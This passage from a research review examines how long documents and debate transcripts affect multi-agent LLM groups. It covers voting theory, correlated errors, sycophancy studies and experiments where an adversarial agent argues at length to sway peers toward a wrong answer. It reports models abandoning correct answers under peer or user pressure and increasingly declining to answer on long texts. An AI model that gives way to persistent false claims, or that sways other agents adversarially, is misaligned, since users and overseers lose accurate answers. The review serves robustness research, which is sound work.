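Eliav (2026), in *Prompt Design at Scale*, tested five models on an invented encyclopedia with up to 8,780 entries about star systems, guilds and creatures. A program generated the entries at random, so no model could know them from training. The text came in six nominal lengths, from 2,000 to 512,000 tokens, and in four formats: plain text, prose, tables, and text with headings and bullet points. In a typical question, the model had to name the star in a given system.

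Up to 64,000 tokens, every model answered at least 98% of these questions correctly in every format. At 128,000, Claude Haiku 4.5 scored between 82% and 87% in three formats but only 38% in plain text, even though the plain version was the shortest, at about 94,000 tokens. Claude Sonnet 5 scored between 85% and 97% at 256,000 tokens and between 67% and 87% at 512,000. Gemini 3.5 Flash still scored at least 93% at the longest length.

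These models, at least, now have trouble with simple lookups only when the text is as long as a novel or longer. The study has not been peer-reviewed. Its questions also name the entry they ask about, which makes the search much easier than in NoLiMa or a detective story.

Reasoning has improved less clearly. *Reasoning Shift* (2026) gave models competition maths problems alone, after long irrelevant input, or as one part of a larger task. Scores fell by 9% for gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K2 Thinking, 12% for Qwen3.5-27B and 15% for Gemini 3 Flash Preview. The models also wrote up to 74% fewer reasoning tokens on the same problems. A model that stops reasoning early has fewer chances to notice a contradiction, such as one between an alibi and a snowed-in railway line.

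### False claims after a long text

Eliav's study is also one of the few to vary a document's length and then give the model a false claim about the document. In one example, the encyclopedia gives a star's width as 412,000 kilometres, and the user says it is 500,000 and asks whether that is right.

The models hardly ever agreed. The highest rate for any combination of model, length and format was 8.3%, or 5 of 60 responses, and there were only 19 such responses in the whole study. What increased was the share of responses in which the model declined to answer, shown here as percentages:

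| Model | 2,000 tokens | 16,000 | 64,000 | 128,000 | 256,000 | 512,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.0 | 14.2 | 70.4 | 89.6 | – | – |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 15.4 | 5.8 | 31.7 | 21.7 | 57.9 | 78.8 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0.4 | 0.0 | 0.4 | 4.2 | 35.0 | 25.0 |
| Qwen 27B | 0.8 | 0.0 | 12.5 | 36.2 | – | – |
| Qwen 35B | 3.8 | 9.6 | 8.8 | 15.4 | – | – |

The questions differed between text lengths, which could have caused part of the rise. Eliav therefore also tested the same 20 questions at every length, and the pattern held.

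When a model works alone, declining to answer is much safer than agreeing with a falsehood. In a group, declining can still take a vote away from the right answer. If A and B correctly name the lodger and C names the niece, the lodger wins by two to one, but if B decides that it can't tell, A and C are tied. The System Defense Index would miss this because it counts only switches to the adversary's answer.

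The pressure in Eliav's test was also very mild. The user made one claim without arguing for it and asked for confirmation, which almost invites the model to check. An adversarial agent in a debate argues its case over several rounds.

Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, studied sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user who should be corrected. They sent 3,298 messages designed to invite such agreement to 14 models, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude 4.6 Opus. Lengthening the input with 32,000 tokens of unrelated conversation about maths, science and coding before the message lowered the rate of inappropriate agreement by 1.45 percentage points.

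Distance did reduce the effect of a one-paragraph profile of the user. Placed directly before the message, the profile raised inappropriate agreement by 6.97 points. With the 32,000 tokens of unrelated conversation in between, it added only 3.87 points. If a story loses influence with distance as the profile did, a long transcript would help an adversary who speaks near the end and weaken anything the adversary said early on. The study used only one length, and the users' claims were not about the long text, so the models had no passage to check them against.

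In conversations, the content of earlier exchanges seems to matter more than their length. Eliav describes a study by Karan Prasad, also not peer-reviewed, of 80,433 trials with six models. Longer conversations had a reliable effect on sycophancy only in models with fewer than roughly 20 to 24 billion active parameters (those used for each token). Whether the earlier exchanges leaned towards agreement or correction had a much larger effect. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025) also found that models tended to agree more when they had context from the user, though the results varied between models.

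*Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) tested three models on MMLU questions that they answered correctly even after the options were swapped. In all three, stating a wrong opinion over several rounds overturned more correct answers than stating it in a single round. Debates combine repetition with a growing transcript, so an agent that gives way in round 3 may be reacting to the repeated disagreement rather than to the extra text.

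No published study seems to have taken a passage that a model reads correctly, lengthened the document around it, and then had someone argue persistently for a different reading. Eliav comes closest on length, and the work on repeated opinions comes closest on pressure.

### Uncertainty and giving way

The idea that long texts make agents easier to mislead depends on two assumptions, that a model is less certain of its reading when the text is longer and that a less certain model more readily accepts misleading claims. The rise in refusals is consistent with the first assumption, but a model may also refuse for other reasons, such as training that penalises confident errors.

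The second half makes sense if models treat a claim as evidence and weigh it against the rest of the context. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) supports this view. Models also followed false claims from sources other than the user, and they favored another answer over a user's false belief when the prompt contained stronger grounds for it. Telling the models that the user would see the reply, or that only an independent grader would, made little difference, which suggests that they were not simply trying to please. If this view is right, anything that weakens a model's grasp of the document should give the claim more influence on its answer.

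In *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?* (2026), models received a hint naming a wrong answer, worded either confidently or with hedging, along with different kinds of evidence. In one set of results, counting only responses that committed to an answer, models with "neutral" evidence named the hinted answer 58.6% of the time after a hedged hint and 81.8% after a confident one. With partial evidence for the right answer, the figures were 29.5% and 53.2%. The partial evidence made the hint much less effective, but confident wording reversed most of that drop. The hinted answer could be one the model had given earlier, so the test measures reluctance to drop an old mistake as well as deference to a hint.

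A model's stated confidence may be a poor way to detect this. In *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct* (2026), models saw the answers of simulated peers, without any reasoning. They abandoned correct answers when their peers were unanimously wrong far more often than they corrected wrong answers when their peers were unanimously right. Yet models that followed their peers did not consistently report higher confidence afterwards, so a group that gives more weight to confident members could fail to detect when one has followed the others.

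## What theory predicts when each reader is weaker

A group can do worse on a long text even if no agent ever changes its answer, because a vote among first answers becomes less accurate when each agent reads less accurately. Probability theory predicts the size of that loss and how much more damage a misleading agent can do when the other agents are weak readers.

### Five votes and one adversary

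Suppose five collaborative agents read the clockmaker's story, choose between the lodger and the niece without talking to one another, and vote. At least three must be right. If each agent is right with probability p, independently of the others, the group is right with probability

10p³(1 − p)² + 5p⁴(1 − p) + p⁵

The three terms cover the cases of exactly three, four and five correct answers. This is the setting of Condorcet's jury theorem. If independent voters are each right more than half the time, the probability that the majority is right approaches 1 as the panel grows. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (Sasahara, Naito and Fujie, 2026) restates the theorem for panels of models.

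If an adversarial agent that always votes for the niece replaces one of the five, at least three of the other four must be right for the majority to be right. This happens with probability 4p³(1 − p) + p⁴.

| Accuracy of each reader | Five collaborative agents | Four and an adversary | Cost of the adversary, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.991 | 0.948 | 4.4 |
| 0.8 | 0.942 | 0.819 | 12.3 |
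| 0.7 | 0.837 | 0.652 | 18.5 |
| 0.6 | 0.683 | 0.475 | 20.7 |
| 0.5 | 0.500 | 0.313 | 18.8 |

The adversary lowers the vote's accuracy by about 12 percentage points when the other readers are each 80% accurate, and by about 21 points when they are each 60% accurate. In the weaker group, the vote is also less accurate than any one of those other readers working alone. This happens whenever their individual accuracy is between 0 and about 77%.

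Replacing one of the five readers changes the result only if that reader would have been right and the other four split two against two. If each reader is right with probability p, this happens with probability 6p³(1 − p)², which peaks at p = 0.6. As readers get worse, the loss in accuracy from the replacement therefore grows until p falls to 0.6, then shrinks because the group has less accuracy left to lose.

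A group with an adversary is also more sensitive to small drops in each reader's accuracy. If that accuracy falls from 0.80 to 0.75, the group loses about 5 points without an adversary and 8 with one. A drop of that size is realistic, since small models lost between about 2 and 11 points when researchers added 3,750 tokens of masked filler.

Adding readers helps only if they are accurate enough. If one member in five is an adversary, the correct votes of the other four-fifths must make up more than half of all votes, so each of them must be right more than 62.5% of the time. As the group grows, its majority becomes almost certain to be right if their accuracy is above that level, and almost certain to be wrong if it is below.

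All of this happens before any reader tries to persuade another. A group of weaker readers also starts the discussion with a smaller majority. Among attacked groups that still vote correctly, one changed vote would reverse the result in 50% of cases when readers are 80% accurate, and in 73% when they are 60% accurate.

### When identical readers miss the same passage

These figures assume that agents make mistakes independently. But three copies of one model reading the same story may all miss the stationmaster's remark about the snow.

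A simple model of shared errors has the agents give one shared answer on half of the questions, because they notice and miss the same things, and answer independently on the other half. Each agent's own accuracy stays the same, but voting helps half as much. If each agent is 80% accurate, a majority vote of five is right 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.942 = 87.1% of the time, instead of 94.2%. If each is 60% accurate, the vote is right 64.1% of the time, instead of 68.3%.

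They have also halved the damage the adversary does, to about 6 and 10 points. When four copies give the same answer, one adversary can't outvote them. For the weaker readers, the attacked group improves from 47.5% to 53.8%, though a single reader would still do better. This protects the group only when it votes without discussion and the shared answer is right.

Agreement also becomes much less informative. Sasahara and colleagues point out that a unanimous panel looks the same whether everyone is right or everyone is wrong. When five independent readers with 60% accuracy all agree, they are right 88% of the time. In the shared-error example, that falls to 62%, so five matching answers are little more reliable than one.

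Real models seem to share a large part of their errors. Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, collected 174,384 votes from 28 models on whether short claims, answers, maths solutions and programs were correct. They modelled each judgement as a mixture of a factor common to all agents and noise specific to one agent, with ρ as the correlation between agents. The error that remains even with infinitely many voters is

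Φ(−Φ⁻¹(p) / √ρ)

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. Repeated samples from the same model had a median correlation of 1.00 and a mean of 0.84, and a vote among three of them barely improved on one. Open-weight models from different families had correlations of around 0.6. At that level, an infinite number of 80% accurate voters would reach only 86%, which is less than five independent ones achieve. Voters with 60% accuracy would reach 63%.

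Using several different models doesn't guarantee that their errors will be independent. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a short legal question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A vote among 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions.

Varying the input may help more. *Measuring Public Participation in Local Government* (2026) combined three classifiers that ran on the same model but received different examples or context. Between 24% and 30% of each classifier's errors were unique to it, and the majority vote was more accurate than any of the three. But in shared reading, every agent usually receives the same document in the same order.

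A long text gives identical agents a common reason to fail. If a model makes poor use of the middle of its context, so does every copy. Byerly and Khashabi (2024), in *Self-Consistency Falls Short! The Adverse Effects of Positional Bias on Long-Context Problems*, tested this idea with eight samples per question from models including GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B. The tasks averaged about 3,600 to 18,400 words. Combining the samples significantly improved results in only three of 56 model-task pairs.

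Byerly and Khashabi attribute this to position bias and argue that combining answers makes long-text performance worse. The evidence that combining hurts is weaker than the evidence that it doesn't help. On summaries, scores based on word overlap fell significantly in 19 of 24 pairings, but quality scores assigned by a model fell significantly in only five. The samples were also generated with more randomness than the single answers they were compared with, which could account for part of the loss. Only one of the seven tasks used a plain majority vote, while on the others a model picked the best sample.

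### Other agents' answers as evidence

Once agents read one another's answers, the first round no longer determines the vote. *Multi-LLM Debate* (Estornell and Liu, NeurIPS 2024) treats each agent as a Bayesian reasoner, which updates its beliefs by multiplying together the weight of each piece of evidence. The agent first infers a "latent concept", the underlying idea that explains what it has read, and then writes an answer that fits it. In the clockmaker's story, one concept is that the lodger lied about the train, and another is that the niece killed for the will.

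Writing θ for a concept, their central result is:

P(new answer) ∝ Σ P(new answer | θ) × P(text | θ) × P(θ) × Π P(message | θ)

The sum runs over all concepts, and the final product runs over all messages from the previous round. Everything before that product is what the agent would have concluded alone. The product is the "skew" that the other agents add.

An agent is easier to sway when its own reading gives it weaker evidence. Suppose agent A's reading makes the lodger four times as likely as the niece to be guilty, so A gives him an 80% chance of guilt. Suppose also that each message accusing the niece is twice as likely if she did it as if the lodger did. One such message lowers A's belief in the lodger's guilt to 67%, and two lower it to 50%. An agent that started at 60% falls to 43% after one message and 27% after two. The first message therefore changes which suspect the weaker reader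 favors but not which one A favors, even though both agents give it the same weight.

Estornell and Liu derive three main results:

- In a group of identical agents, the chance that a round changes the most likely concept approaches zero as the group grows, so the debate stands still.
- If enough messages express the same concept, they drown out everything else, including the question itself.
- The more agents share a misconception, the lower the group's expected accuracy after the last round.

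The first two results describe what happens as the number of agents or messages goes to infinity, so they don't show how strong the effect is with five. The experiments used short questions and older models such as GPT-3.5 and Llama 2.

Two of the model's assumptions fit long documents poorly. The first is that an agent's answer depends on the text only through the concept it has inferred, and that the text keeps the same weight in every round. A real agent may return to the document and find the snow after reading A's message, or lose track of the document as the transcript grows. The second is that each message is separate evidence, so the formula multiplies them. If three copies overlooked the same line, their three accusations against the niece contain little more information than one, but the formula counts them three times.

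### Why talking may not help on average

Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, conclude that exchanging answers leaves each agent's expected accuracy unchanged. In their model, every agent holds a weight for each option and picks an option with probability proportional to its weight. After each round, the agent adds one to an option's weight for every agent that picked that option, including itself.

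Suppose five identical agents each start with a weight of 3 on the lodger, the right answer, and 2 on the niece, which gives each a 60% belief in the lodger. On average, three will name the lodger and two the niece. Each agent's new weights are then 6 and 4, so its belief is still 60%. In a particular debate, all five might name the lodger and raise the belief to 80%, or only one might and lower it to 40%. These movements cancel out on average, so the belief is a martingale, a process whose expected next value equals its present value.

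The proof requires that an agent's belief equal the average belief of the agents it hears from. Identical agents that all hear one another meet this condition, but agents connected in a line or a ring may not. If agents start with different beliefs, the group's average belief can still be a martingale, provided all agents hear one another and have the same total weight.

Voting, by contrast, improves accuracy in this model as long as the right answer is more likely than any other. On a long document, that condition can hold for some questions and fail for others. If the language model usually misses the snow and notices the quarrel, the niece becomes the most likely answer, and adding voters makes that error more likely.

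Choi and colleagues tested groups of five agents on seven sets of short tasks. With Qwen2.5-7B, a single agent averaged 72.1% accuracy, a vote without debate 76.9%, a two-round debate 73.8% and a five-round debate 70.5%. Voting without debate also had the highest average with Llama 3.1 8B. The average accuracy of individual agents stayed roughly level during debate on most tasks, but Qwen's fell from 49.4% to 40.5% over five rounds of formal logic questions, so debate is only approximately neutral in its effect on individual accuracy.

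These results appear to contradict the original debate study by Du and colleagues, in which debate clearly beat voting on arithmetic. The way software extracts the answers may explain part of the difference. Choi and colleagues also found debate ahead, 75.3% to 67.0%, when they used the earlier study's extraction method on school maths problems. When they required a fixed answer format, voting led 94.0% to 88.7%.

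An adversary breaks the symmetry because it always adds weight to the wrong option and never updates. If an adversary replaces one member of the group in the example, the other agents' expected belief in the lodger falls from 60% to 54% after one exchange, 50% after two and 48% after three. For agents that start with weights of 4 and 1, it falls from 80% to 64% after three exchanges, also a loss of one fifth.

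In this model, the larger the total of an agent's weights, the less each exchange changes its belief. With starting weights of 30 and 20, the belief is again 60%, but three exchanges lower it only to 57%. Accuracy and firmness are therefore separate, and a long text could reduce either one. After reading a novel, an agent might still usually pick the lodger but hold that answer so weakly that a few messages change it.

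Counting answers also leaves out the possibility that an agent might check an argument, which is the main reason to hold a debate. *Learning from Self-Debate* (2026) adds each agent's private critique of the discussion to the theoretical model. If the critique tends to favour the truth, the expected belief in the right answer rises. *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) derives a similar rise when agents give more weight to confident answers, provided that confidence goes with being right. Some language models do seem to do better than neutral mixing would. In *When Debate Helps* (2026), debate gave Qwen3-4B a persistent gain over voting but gave Qwen2.5-3B little gain.

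Agents may not be able to make that check on a long text. An agent can easily verify a remark about snow in a two-page story, but if it can't find the remark in a novel, it has little to go on besides how many agents are on each side and how convincing they sound.

### What fault-tolerance bounds guarantee

In distributed computing, a member is called Byzantine if it may behave arbitrarily, for example by sending different messages to different neighbours. Protocols designed to tolerate Byzantine members let the others agree as long as the number of faulty members is limited.

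But agents can agree on a wrong answer, and classical theory usually has no category for an agent that follows every rule but misreads the story. *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* (Lee, Yun and colleagues, 2026) counts honest but wrong agents as faulty, alongside adversaries. Each agent scores its neighbours' answers, discards up to F of the lowest-scoring ones that fall below its own score, and revises its answer using the rest.

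The guarantee holds if no agent receives messages from more than F faulty neighbours and the network is "(F + 1)-robust". A network is (F + 1)-robust if, for any two separate subgroups, at least one contains an agent that receives messages from F + 1 or more agents outside its subgroup. Five agents that all receive messages from one another meet this robustness condition for F = 2.

With one adversary among the five, at most one of the other four can therefore be wrong. As in the vote, the chance of that is 81.9% if each is right 80% of the time and 47.5% if each is right 60% of the time. The theorem is valid for both groups, but its conditions hold much less often in the weaker one. An engineer also can't set F in advance, because the number of honest mistakes changes with each question and probably rises with the length of the text.

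Even when the conditions hold, the filter guarantees only that the scoring agent gives every surviving answer at least as high a score as the lowest-scoring answer from a reliable agent. If the scoring agent has missed the snow, it may give the accusation against the niece a high score and discard the correct answer.

Claims of extreme fault tolerance therefore need care. *Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System* (2025) reports strong results with 85.7% of agents faulty, using a method that gives more weight to confident agents. Lee and colleagues tested this method with seven agents, including an adversary that always claimed full confidence. On 30 commonsense questions, with all agents connected, accuracy fell from 85% to 17% among the four stronger honest agents and from 72% to 17% among the two weaker ones. With Lee and colleagues' own method, accuracy went from 83% to 82% among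 the stronger agents and from 77% to 80% among the weaker ones. The questions were short, so neither result shows whether agents can score claims about a long document.

### Predictions to test

These models make different predictions about what should happen as a document grows:

- If length harms groups only by lowering individual accuracy, groups should do equally well on long and short texts when single agents are equally accurate on both. A remaining gap would point to shared errors or to persuasion.
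- In first-round votes by five agents with independent errors, replacing one with an adversary should cost the most when the readers are about 60% accurate. An experiment with only two text lengths could miss this peak.
- If long texts cause shared errors, copies of a model should choose the same wrong answer more often as the text grows, even on questions where individual accuracy stays level. Voting should then help less.
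- If long texts make agents less firm, fewer misleading messages should be enough to overturn a correct first answer. This could happen without any drop in first-round accuracy.
- Without an adversary, average accuracy should stay level from round to round if agents merely count answers, and rise if they check claims against the document. If length makes checking harder, the rise should shrink as the document grows.

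## Controlled experiments on groups

Testing most of those predictions would require documents of different lengths, but the four experiments described here used only short questions. They instead varied the number, content and length of the messages an agent reads during the discussion. Their results help show whether groups make mistakes because the transcript is long or because of what it contains.

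### Padding every conversation to the same length

A larger group writes a longer transcript, so if accuracy falls as agents join, either the extra agents or the extra text could be the cause. Li and colleagues tried to separate these effects. Their agents spoke in turn for three rounds, each reading everything said so far, and the first speaker wrote the final answer. Without a control for length, groups running on Llama 3.1 70B did much worse as they grew. On formal logic questions, a single agent scored 58.8% and eight agents scored 25.5%, about the 25% expected from guessing among four options.

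For the controlled test, Li and colleagues switched to Qwen2.5-72B and three exam subjects. They added neutral filler to each conversation until its total length was the same for every group size. If length alone had caused the decline, accuracy should have stayed level as the group grew. On abstract algebra, accuracy rose from 60.78% with two agents to 72.55% with four, then fell to 64.71% with eight. On philosophy, it peaked at 98.04% with four and six agents. On college physics, it stayed at 72.55% from three to six agents and dropped at eight. Li and colleagues attributed the decline to "coordination overhead", meaning redundant messages and conflicting lines of reasoning, rather than to long context.

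There are too few data to support that conclusion. Each group answered each subject's 17 questions three times, giving 51 answers per subject. In abstract algebra, the fall from 72.55% to 64.71% is a drop from 37 correct answers to 33. If all 51 answers were independent, the 95% margin of error on that difference would be about 18 percentage points, more than twice the fall. Three attempts at the same question are not independent, which widens the margin, but using the same questions for every group size narrows it. The paper does not report how much the padded runs differed from one another. In the unpadded runs on college physics, Llama's standard deviation exceeded 12 points in groups of two to four.

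The padded test also can't show what caused Llama's steep decline in formal logic, because it used only Qwen.

The test also does not show that length is harmless. All the padded conversations were equally long, so any harm from length could have lowered every score by a similar amount without changing the shape of the curve. Measuring that harm would require comparing the same group with and without padding. An appendix puts Qwen's best score on college physics at 86.27%, apparently without padding, which is seven more correct answers than the padded peak. That would suggest that length does lower scores, but the appendix also gives two different peaks for Llama on the same subject, 50.98% and 60.78%, so these figures may not be comparable.

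Li and colleagues also tried a group chat built with AutoGen, a software framework for conversations between agents. In this setup, Llama scored 75% on abstract algebra with four or five agents and 50% with six. A gradual increase in difficulty coordinating doesn't easily explain a 25-point drop from adding one agent. A score of 75% is impossible with 51 answers, so this test must have used a different number of questions or lost some answers.

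One of their transcripts is better evidence of a coordination problem than the averages are. Three agents had to find the zeros of x⁵ + 3x³ + x² + 2x modulo 5, meaning the values of x from 0 to 4 that make it divisible by 5. The correct answer is 0 and 4. One agent correctly ruled out 1 but then used x³ + 2x + 1, which is not in the question, to check 2. The others accepted the result, and nobody checked 3 or 4. In the last round, another agent said that 0 was the only zero of x³ + 2x + 1, which has no zeros modulo 5, and the group answered "0".

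In a discussion of nine short messages, the agents lost track of a one-line question that was still in their context, so this kind of failure doesn't require a long document or transcript. It could well be more common with stories, where a misquoted detail is harder to notice than a misquoted formula.

### Peers' messages against irrelevant text

Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), in *The Cost of Consensus*, changed what the extra text contained. Ten copies of one small model each answered a question and then revised their answers twice, after which the most common answer won. The revisions took place under three conditions:

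- **Debate:** each agent saw its own previous answer and those of its nine peers, with up to 140 tokens of reasoning from each peer.
- **Self-correction:** each agent saw only its own previous answer.
- **Irrelevant text:** each agent saw reasoning that its peers had written about unrelated problems.

The questions came from GSM-Hard, a set of school maths problems with unusually large numbers, and from difficult MMLU subjects such as college physics and formal logic, which the paper calls MMLU-Hard. Qwen2.5-7B answered 1,017 of the maths problems. Every other combination of model and benchmark used 100 questions, and each test ran three times.

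The table gives group accuracy after the final round and two measures of individual agents' behavior in the debates, all as percentages. The vulnerability rate is the share of agents with a correct answer in one round that give a wrong one in the next. The last column shows how often agents gave the answer that was most common among their peers in the previous round.

| Benchmark and model | Debate | Irrelevant text | Self-correction | Vulnerability rate | Gave the majority answer |
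|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM-Hard, Qwen2.5-7B | 58.8 | 63.2 | 61.0 | 6.9 | 73.4 |
| GSM-Hard, Ministral 3 8B | 20.7 | 31.3 | 48.3 | 70.0 | 26.5 |
| GSM-Hard, Llama 3.1 8B | 39.3 | 40.3 | 41.0 | 10.9 | 58.4 |
| MMLU-Hard, Qwen2.5-7B | 60.7 | 65.0 | 66.7 | 12.9 | 85.5 |
| MMLU-Hard, Ministral 3 8B | 62.0 | 65.3 | 65.3 | 14.8 | 80.5 |
| MMLU-Hard, Llama 3.1 8B | 45.0 | 43.7 | 47.7 | 21.4 | 70.2 |

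Self-correction beat debate in all six rows, though the two Llama differences could be due to chance. *Talk Isn't Always Cheap* had already found that accuracy can fall during a debate, even when stronger models outnumber weaker ones. Bertalanič and Fortuna add a way to estimate how much of the loss comes from reading more text of any kind.

In five of the six rows, replacing self-correction with irrelevant text had little or no effect, changing accuracy by between −4.0 and +2.2 points. For Ministral on the maths problems, however, irrelevant text lowered accuracy by 17.0 points and debate lowered it by a further 10.6, so irrelevant text accounted for more than half of the loss. This is the best evidence in these experiments that extra text alone can harm a group, but irrelevant text did not lower the same model's accuracy on MMLU-Hard.

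The content of the peers' messages usually did some harm of its own, as groups scored lower after reading relevant messages than after reading irrelevant ones in every row but the last. The comparison isn't perfectly matched, because total prompts in the irrelevant-text condition were 8% to 30% shorter than in debate. The irrelevant text was also coherent reasoning, which may have helped some agents by showing them useful ways to calculate. Bertalanič and Fortuna suggest this may be why Qwen did best on maths after reading irrelevant messages.

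### How many agents really gave way

Ministral's vulnerability rate on the maths problems was 70.0%, far above the other five rates, which ranged from 6.9% to 21.4%. Irrelevant text also reduced performance most for this combination of model and task.

Debate clearly made the Ministral groups lose correct answers. In 100 of 300 attempts, they got the right answer through self-correction but not through debate. In 96 of those 100, at least one agent had been right before the debate, and in 56 a majority had been right.

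On the same problems, Qwen agents abandoned a correct answer 6.9% of the time in debate, 6.2% in self-correction and 7.1% with irrelevant text. They would apparently have made most of these changes without any peers, so a vulnerability rate can't be used to measure influence without a comparison to agents working alone. The MuSR attack experiment has the same limitation.

The figures for adopting the majority answer, which run as high as 85.5%, need even more care because the paper defines them in two ways. Bertalanič and Fortuna describe them as the probability that an agent abandons its own reasoning for the majority's answer. But in captions elsewhere, they define the same measure as the share of all agents whose answer matches the majority's, which would include agents that held that answer from the start. Before any debate, an average of 87.2% of Qwen's agents on MMLU-Hard already gave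 the group's most common answer.

Results from the irrelevant-text condition also suggest that the measure counts matches and gives little information about how many agents changed their minds. In that condition, the "majority answer" belonged to a different question, yet agents on MMLU-Hard still matched it between 23.9% and 25.4% of the time, about what chance would produce with four options.

### What happened when agents read more

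In a simple test of transcript length from the same study, each Qwen2.5-7B agent read the output of two, four or all nine of its peers. Groups scored 59.7%, 56.7% and 58.8% respectively on the maths problems, and 60.7%, 59.7% and 60.7% on MMLU-Hard. Total token use more than doubled from the smallest setting to the largest, but accuracy showed no downward trend.

When agents read more peers' responses, their groups agreed more but did not become more accurate. On MMLU-Hard, the average share of agents giving the most common answer rose from 81.6% with two peers to 90.1% with nine.

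However, even in the longest debates, the prompts came to only about 2,000 tokens per agent. The test rules out a large effect of transcript length for this model over that narrow range, but not for a 20,000-token discussion.

Longer peer messages also caused a problem that could easily be mistaken for bad reasoning. In an early version of the MMLU-Hard test, each agent could write at most 350 tokens. After reading its peers' messages, Ministral wrote longer and longer explanations and often ran out of space before giving an answer. By the third round, the software could not read 82.2% of its replies in debate, compared with 30.3% in self-correction. Debate trailed self-correction by 26.3 points, but the gap shrank to 3.3 points when Bertalanič and Fortuna raised the limit to 1,024 tokens.

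That artefact doesn't explain Ministral's losses on the maths problems, where fewer than 1% of replies were unreadable. But it could affect any experiment with long documents or transcripts, especially one that counts missing answers as wrong.

Two smaller tests provide limited evidence about other models. On 100 maths problems, Qwen2.5-32B scored 63.0% with self-correction, 58.6% in debate and 59.0% with irrelevant text, so relevant and irrelevant text did about equal harm. Qwen3-8B, run as a reasoning model that thinks at length before it answers, scored 90.0% on MMLU-Hard with debate, against 87.0% with self-correction and 86.0% in a vote without any exchange. On maths, it did slightly worse with debate. Its agents changed their answers in only 2.2% to 6.1% of cases, far less often than the other models. The test covered only one reasoning model and 100 questions per benchmark, but it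 suggests that newer models may not share the weaknesses of the small ones in the table.

### Lengthening one adversary's argument

Every agent in those groups was trying to answer correctly. In *Social Dynamics as Critical Vulnerabilities that Undermine Objective Decision-Making in LLM Collectives*, Ko, Shin and colleagues (2026) added adversarial agents and varied the length of one adversary's argument. A "representative" agent read a question and the opinions of five peers, in random order, and then gave a final answer without explaining it. One peer argued for a fixed wrong answer in one sentence, three sentences, five sentences, one paragraph or three paragraphs. There was only one exchange, so the adversary never replied to objections.

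Longer arguments lowered accuracy on most tasks. The clearest results come from BBQ, a benchmark that measures social bias with questions about short scenes. Each scene has an ambiguous version, where the correct answer is "unknown", and a version that adds the fact needed to answer the question.

- When the representative ran on Qwen2.5 7B, accuracy fell by about 3 to 4 points in both versions as the argument grew from one sentence to three paragraphs.
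- When it ran on Qwen2.5 14B, accuracy hardly changed on the ambiguous scenes. On the scenes with a clear answer, it began to fall at three sentences and was down by about 10 points at three paragraphs.

The larger model was therefore most vulnerable when the answer was in the text it had just read. In one example, the other peers each gave the correct answer in a single sentence, while the adversary argued for five sentences that there was too little information to answer. The representative adopted the adversary's answer and repeated its wording.

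This result is relevant to the low scores on MuSR, whose questions also depend on a text. The passages in BBQ are only a few sentences long, so a three-paragraph argument would probably be longer than the passage it misrepresents. Models can evidently follow a long message over a short text that contains the answer. Testing whether they do so more readily when the text is long would require presenting the same arguments after passages of different lengths.

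The split between the two versions could also arise because the model tends to answer "unknown" whenever someone raises doubts. Such a model would look robust on the ambiguous scenes, where "unknown" is correct, and weak on the others. The example fits this explanation as well as it fits a general tendency to be swayed by long arguments.

The experiment also can't separate the effect of an argument's length from the effect of its content. Three paragraphs have room for more reasons, invented facts and answers to likely objections than one sentence does. A fairer test of length alone would pad the one-sentence argument with repetition or empty phrases until it was as long as the longest version.

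Other results from Ko and colleagues suggest that content matters a good deal. Stronger models were more effective adversaries, although their arguments were typically fewer than 10 words longer than weaker models' arguments. Telling adversaries to sound like an expert or to argue logically also lowered the 14B model's accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, while changing the length of their arguments by only about five words. The same instructions gave them no extra advantage against the 7B model.

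Accuracy also depended on the number of adversaries. With one-sentence arguments, the more capable models stayed fairly accurate with one or two adversaries among the five peers, but their accuracy collapsed with three. Using o4-mini, a reasoning model, as the representative did not prevent the collapse.

### When an agent changes its mind

Comparing final answers shows how often agents switch, but not which part of a message persuaded them. In *Who Convinced Whom?*, Batra, Thukral and colleagues (2026) examined individual turns. They tested groups of three identical agents, running on Qwen3.5-9B, Llama 3.1 8B or Gemma-4-E4B, with 2,400 questions about knowledge, moral judgement and safety. For comparison, the agents also revised their answers alone for the same number of rounds.

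One experiment reran each turn in which an agent had changed its answer, but forced the agent to answer straight after reading, before writing any reasoning. Qwen's forced answer matched the new answer from the original turn 65.4% of the time in debates and 22.3% of the time when agents worked alone. The figures were 52.4% and 35.4% for Llama, and 48.5% and 12.6% for Gemma.

So in about half or more of the switches, the agent was already leaning towards its new answer before it began its explanation. When B switches from the lodger to the niece and gives a paragraph of reasons, the paragraph may have played no part in the switch. A careful-looking explanation is therefore weak evidence that an agent went back to the text. Some difference between debating agents and agents working alone is unsurprising, because only the debating agents have just read the alternative answer in a peer's message.

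Batra and colleagues then tested whether extra text before the forced answer would weaken the effect. With Qwen, they inserted a neutral sentence about working carefully, repeated until it was as long as the agent's own reasoning, and it made almost no difference. But when they inserted reasoning from a different question, the gap between debating agents and agents working alone shrank from 43.0 points to 4.6.

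The kind of text evidently mattered far more than the amount. Unrelated reasoning may have displaced the peer's message, or it may only have disrupted the forced answer. If it displaced the message, a long discussion could weaken the influence of both the document and an early adversary.

To find out which parts of the peers' messages influence an agent, they removed parts of the messages and measured how far the odds shifted from the agent's own answer to the peers'. For Qwen, the peers' answers alone multiplied the odds by about 1.8, while their reasoning without the final answer multiplied them by about 3.7. This fits the finding by Ko and colleagues that longer arguments do more damage, since a longer argument usually contains more reasoning. It also suggests that models of group debate based only on answer counts leave out most of what influences an agent.

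Swapping the labels on the messages affected the odds much more than changing their order. When a peer's unchanged text appeared under the heading of the agent's own previous answer, the odds in that text's favour rose by a factor of 2.1 to 3.7. Moving the agent's own previous answer from after its peers' messages to before them changed the odds by at most about 3% in any of the three models.

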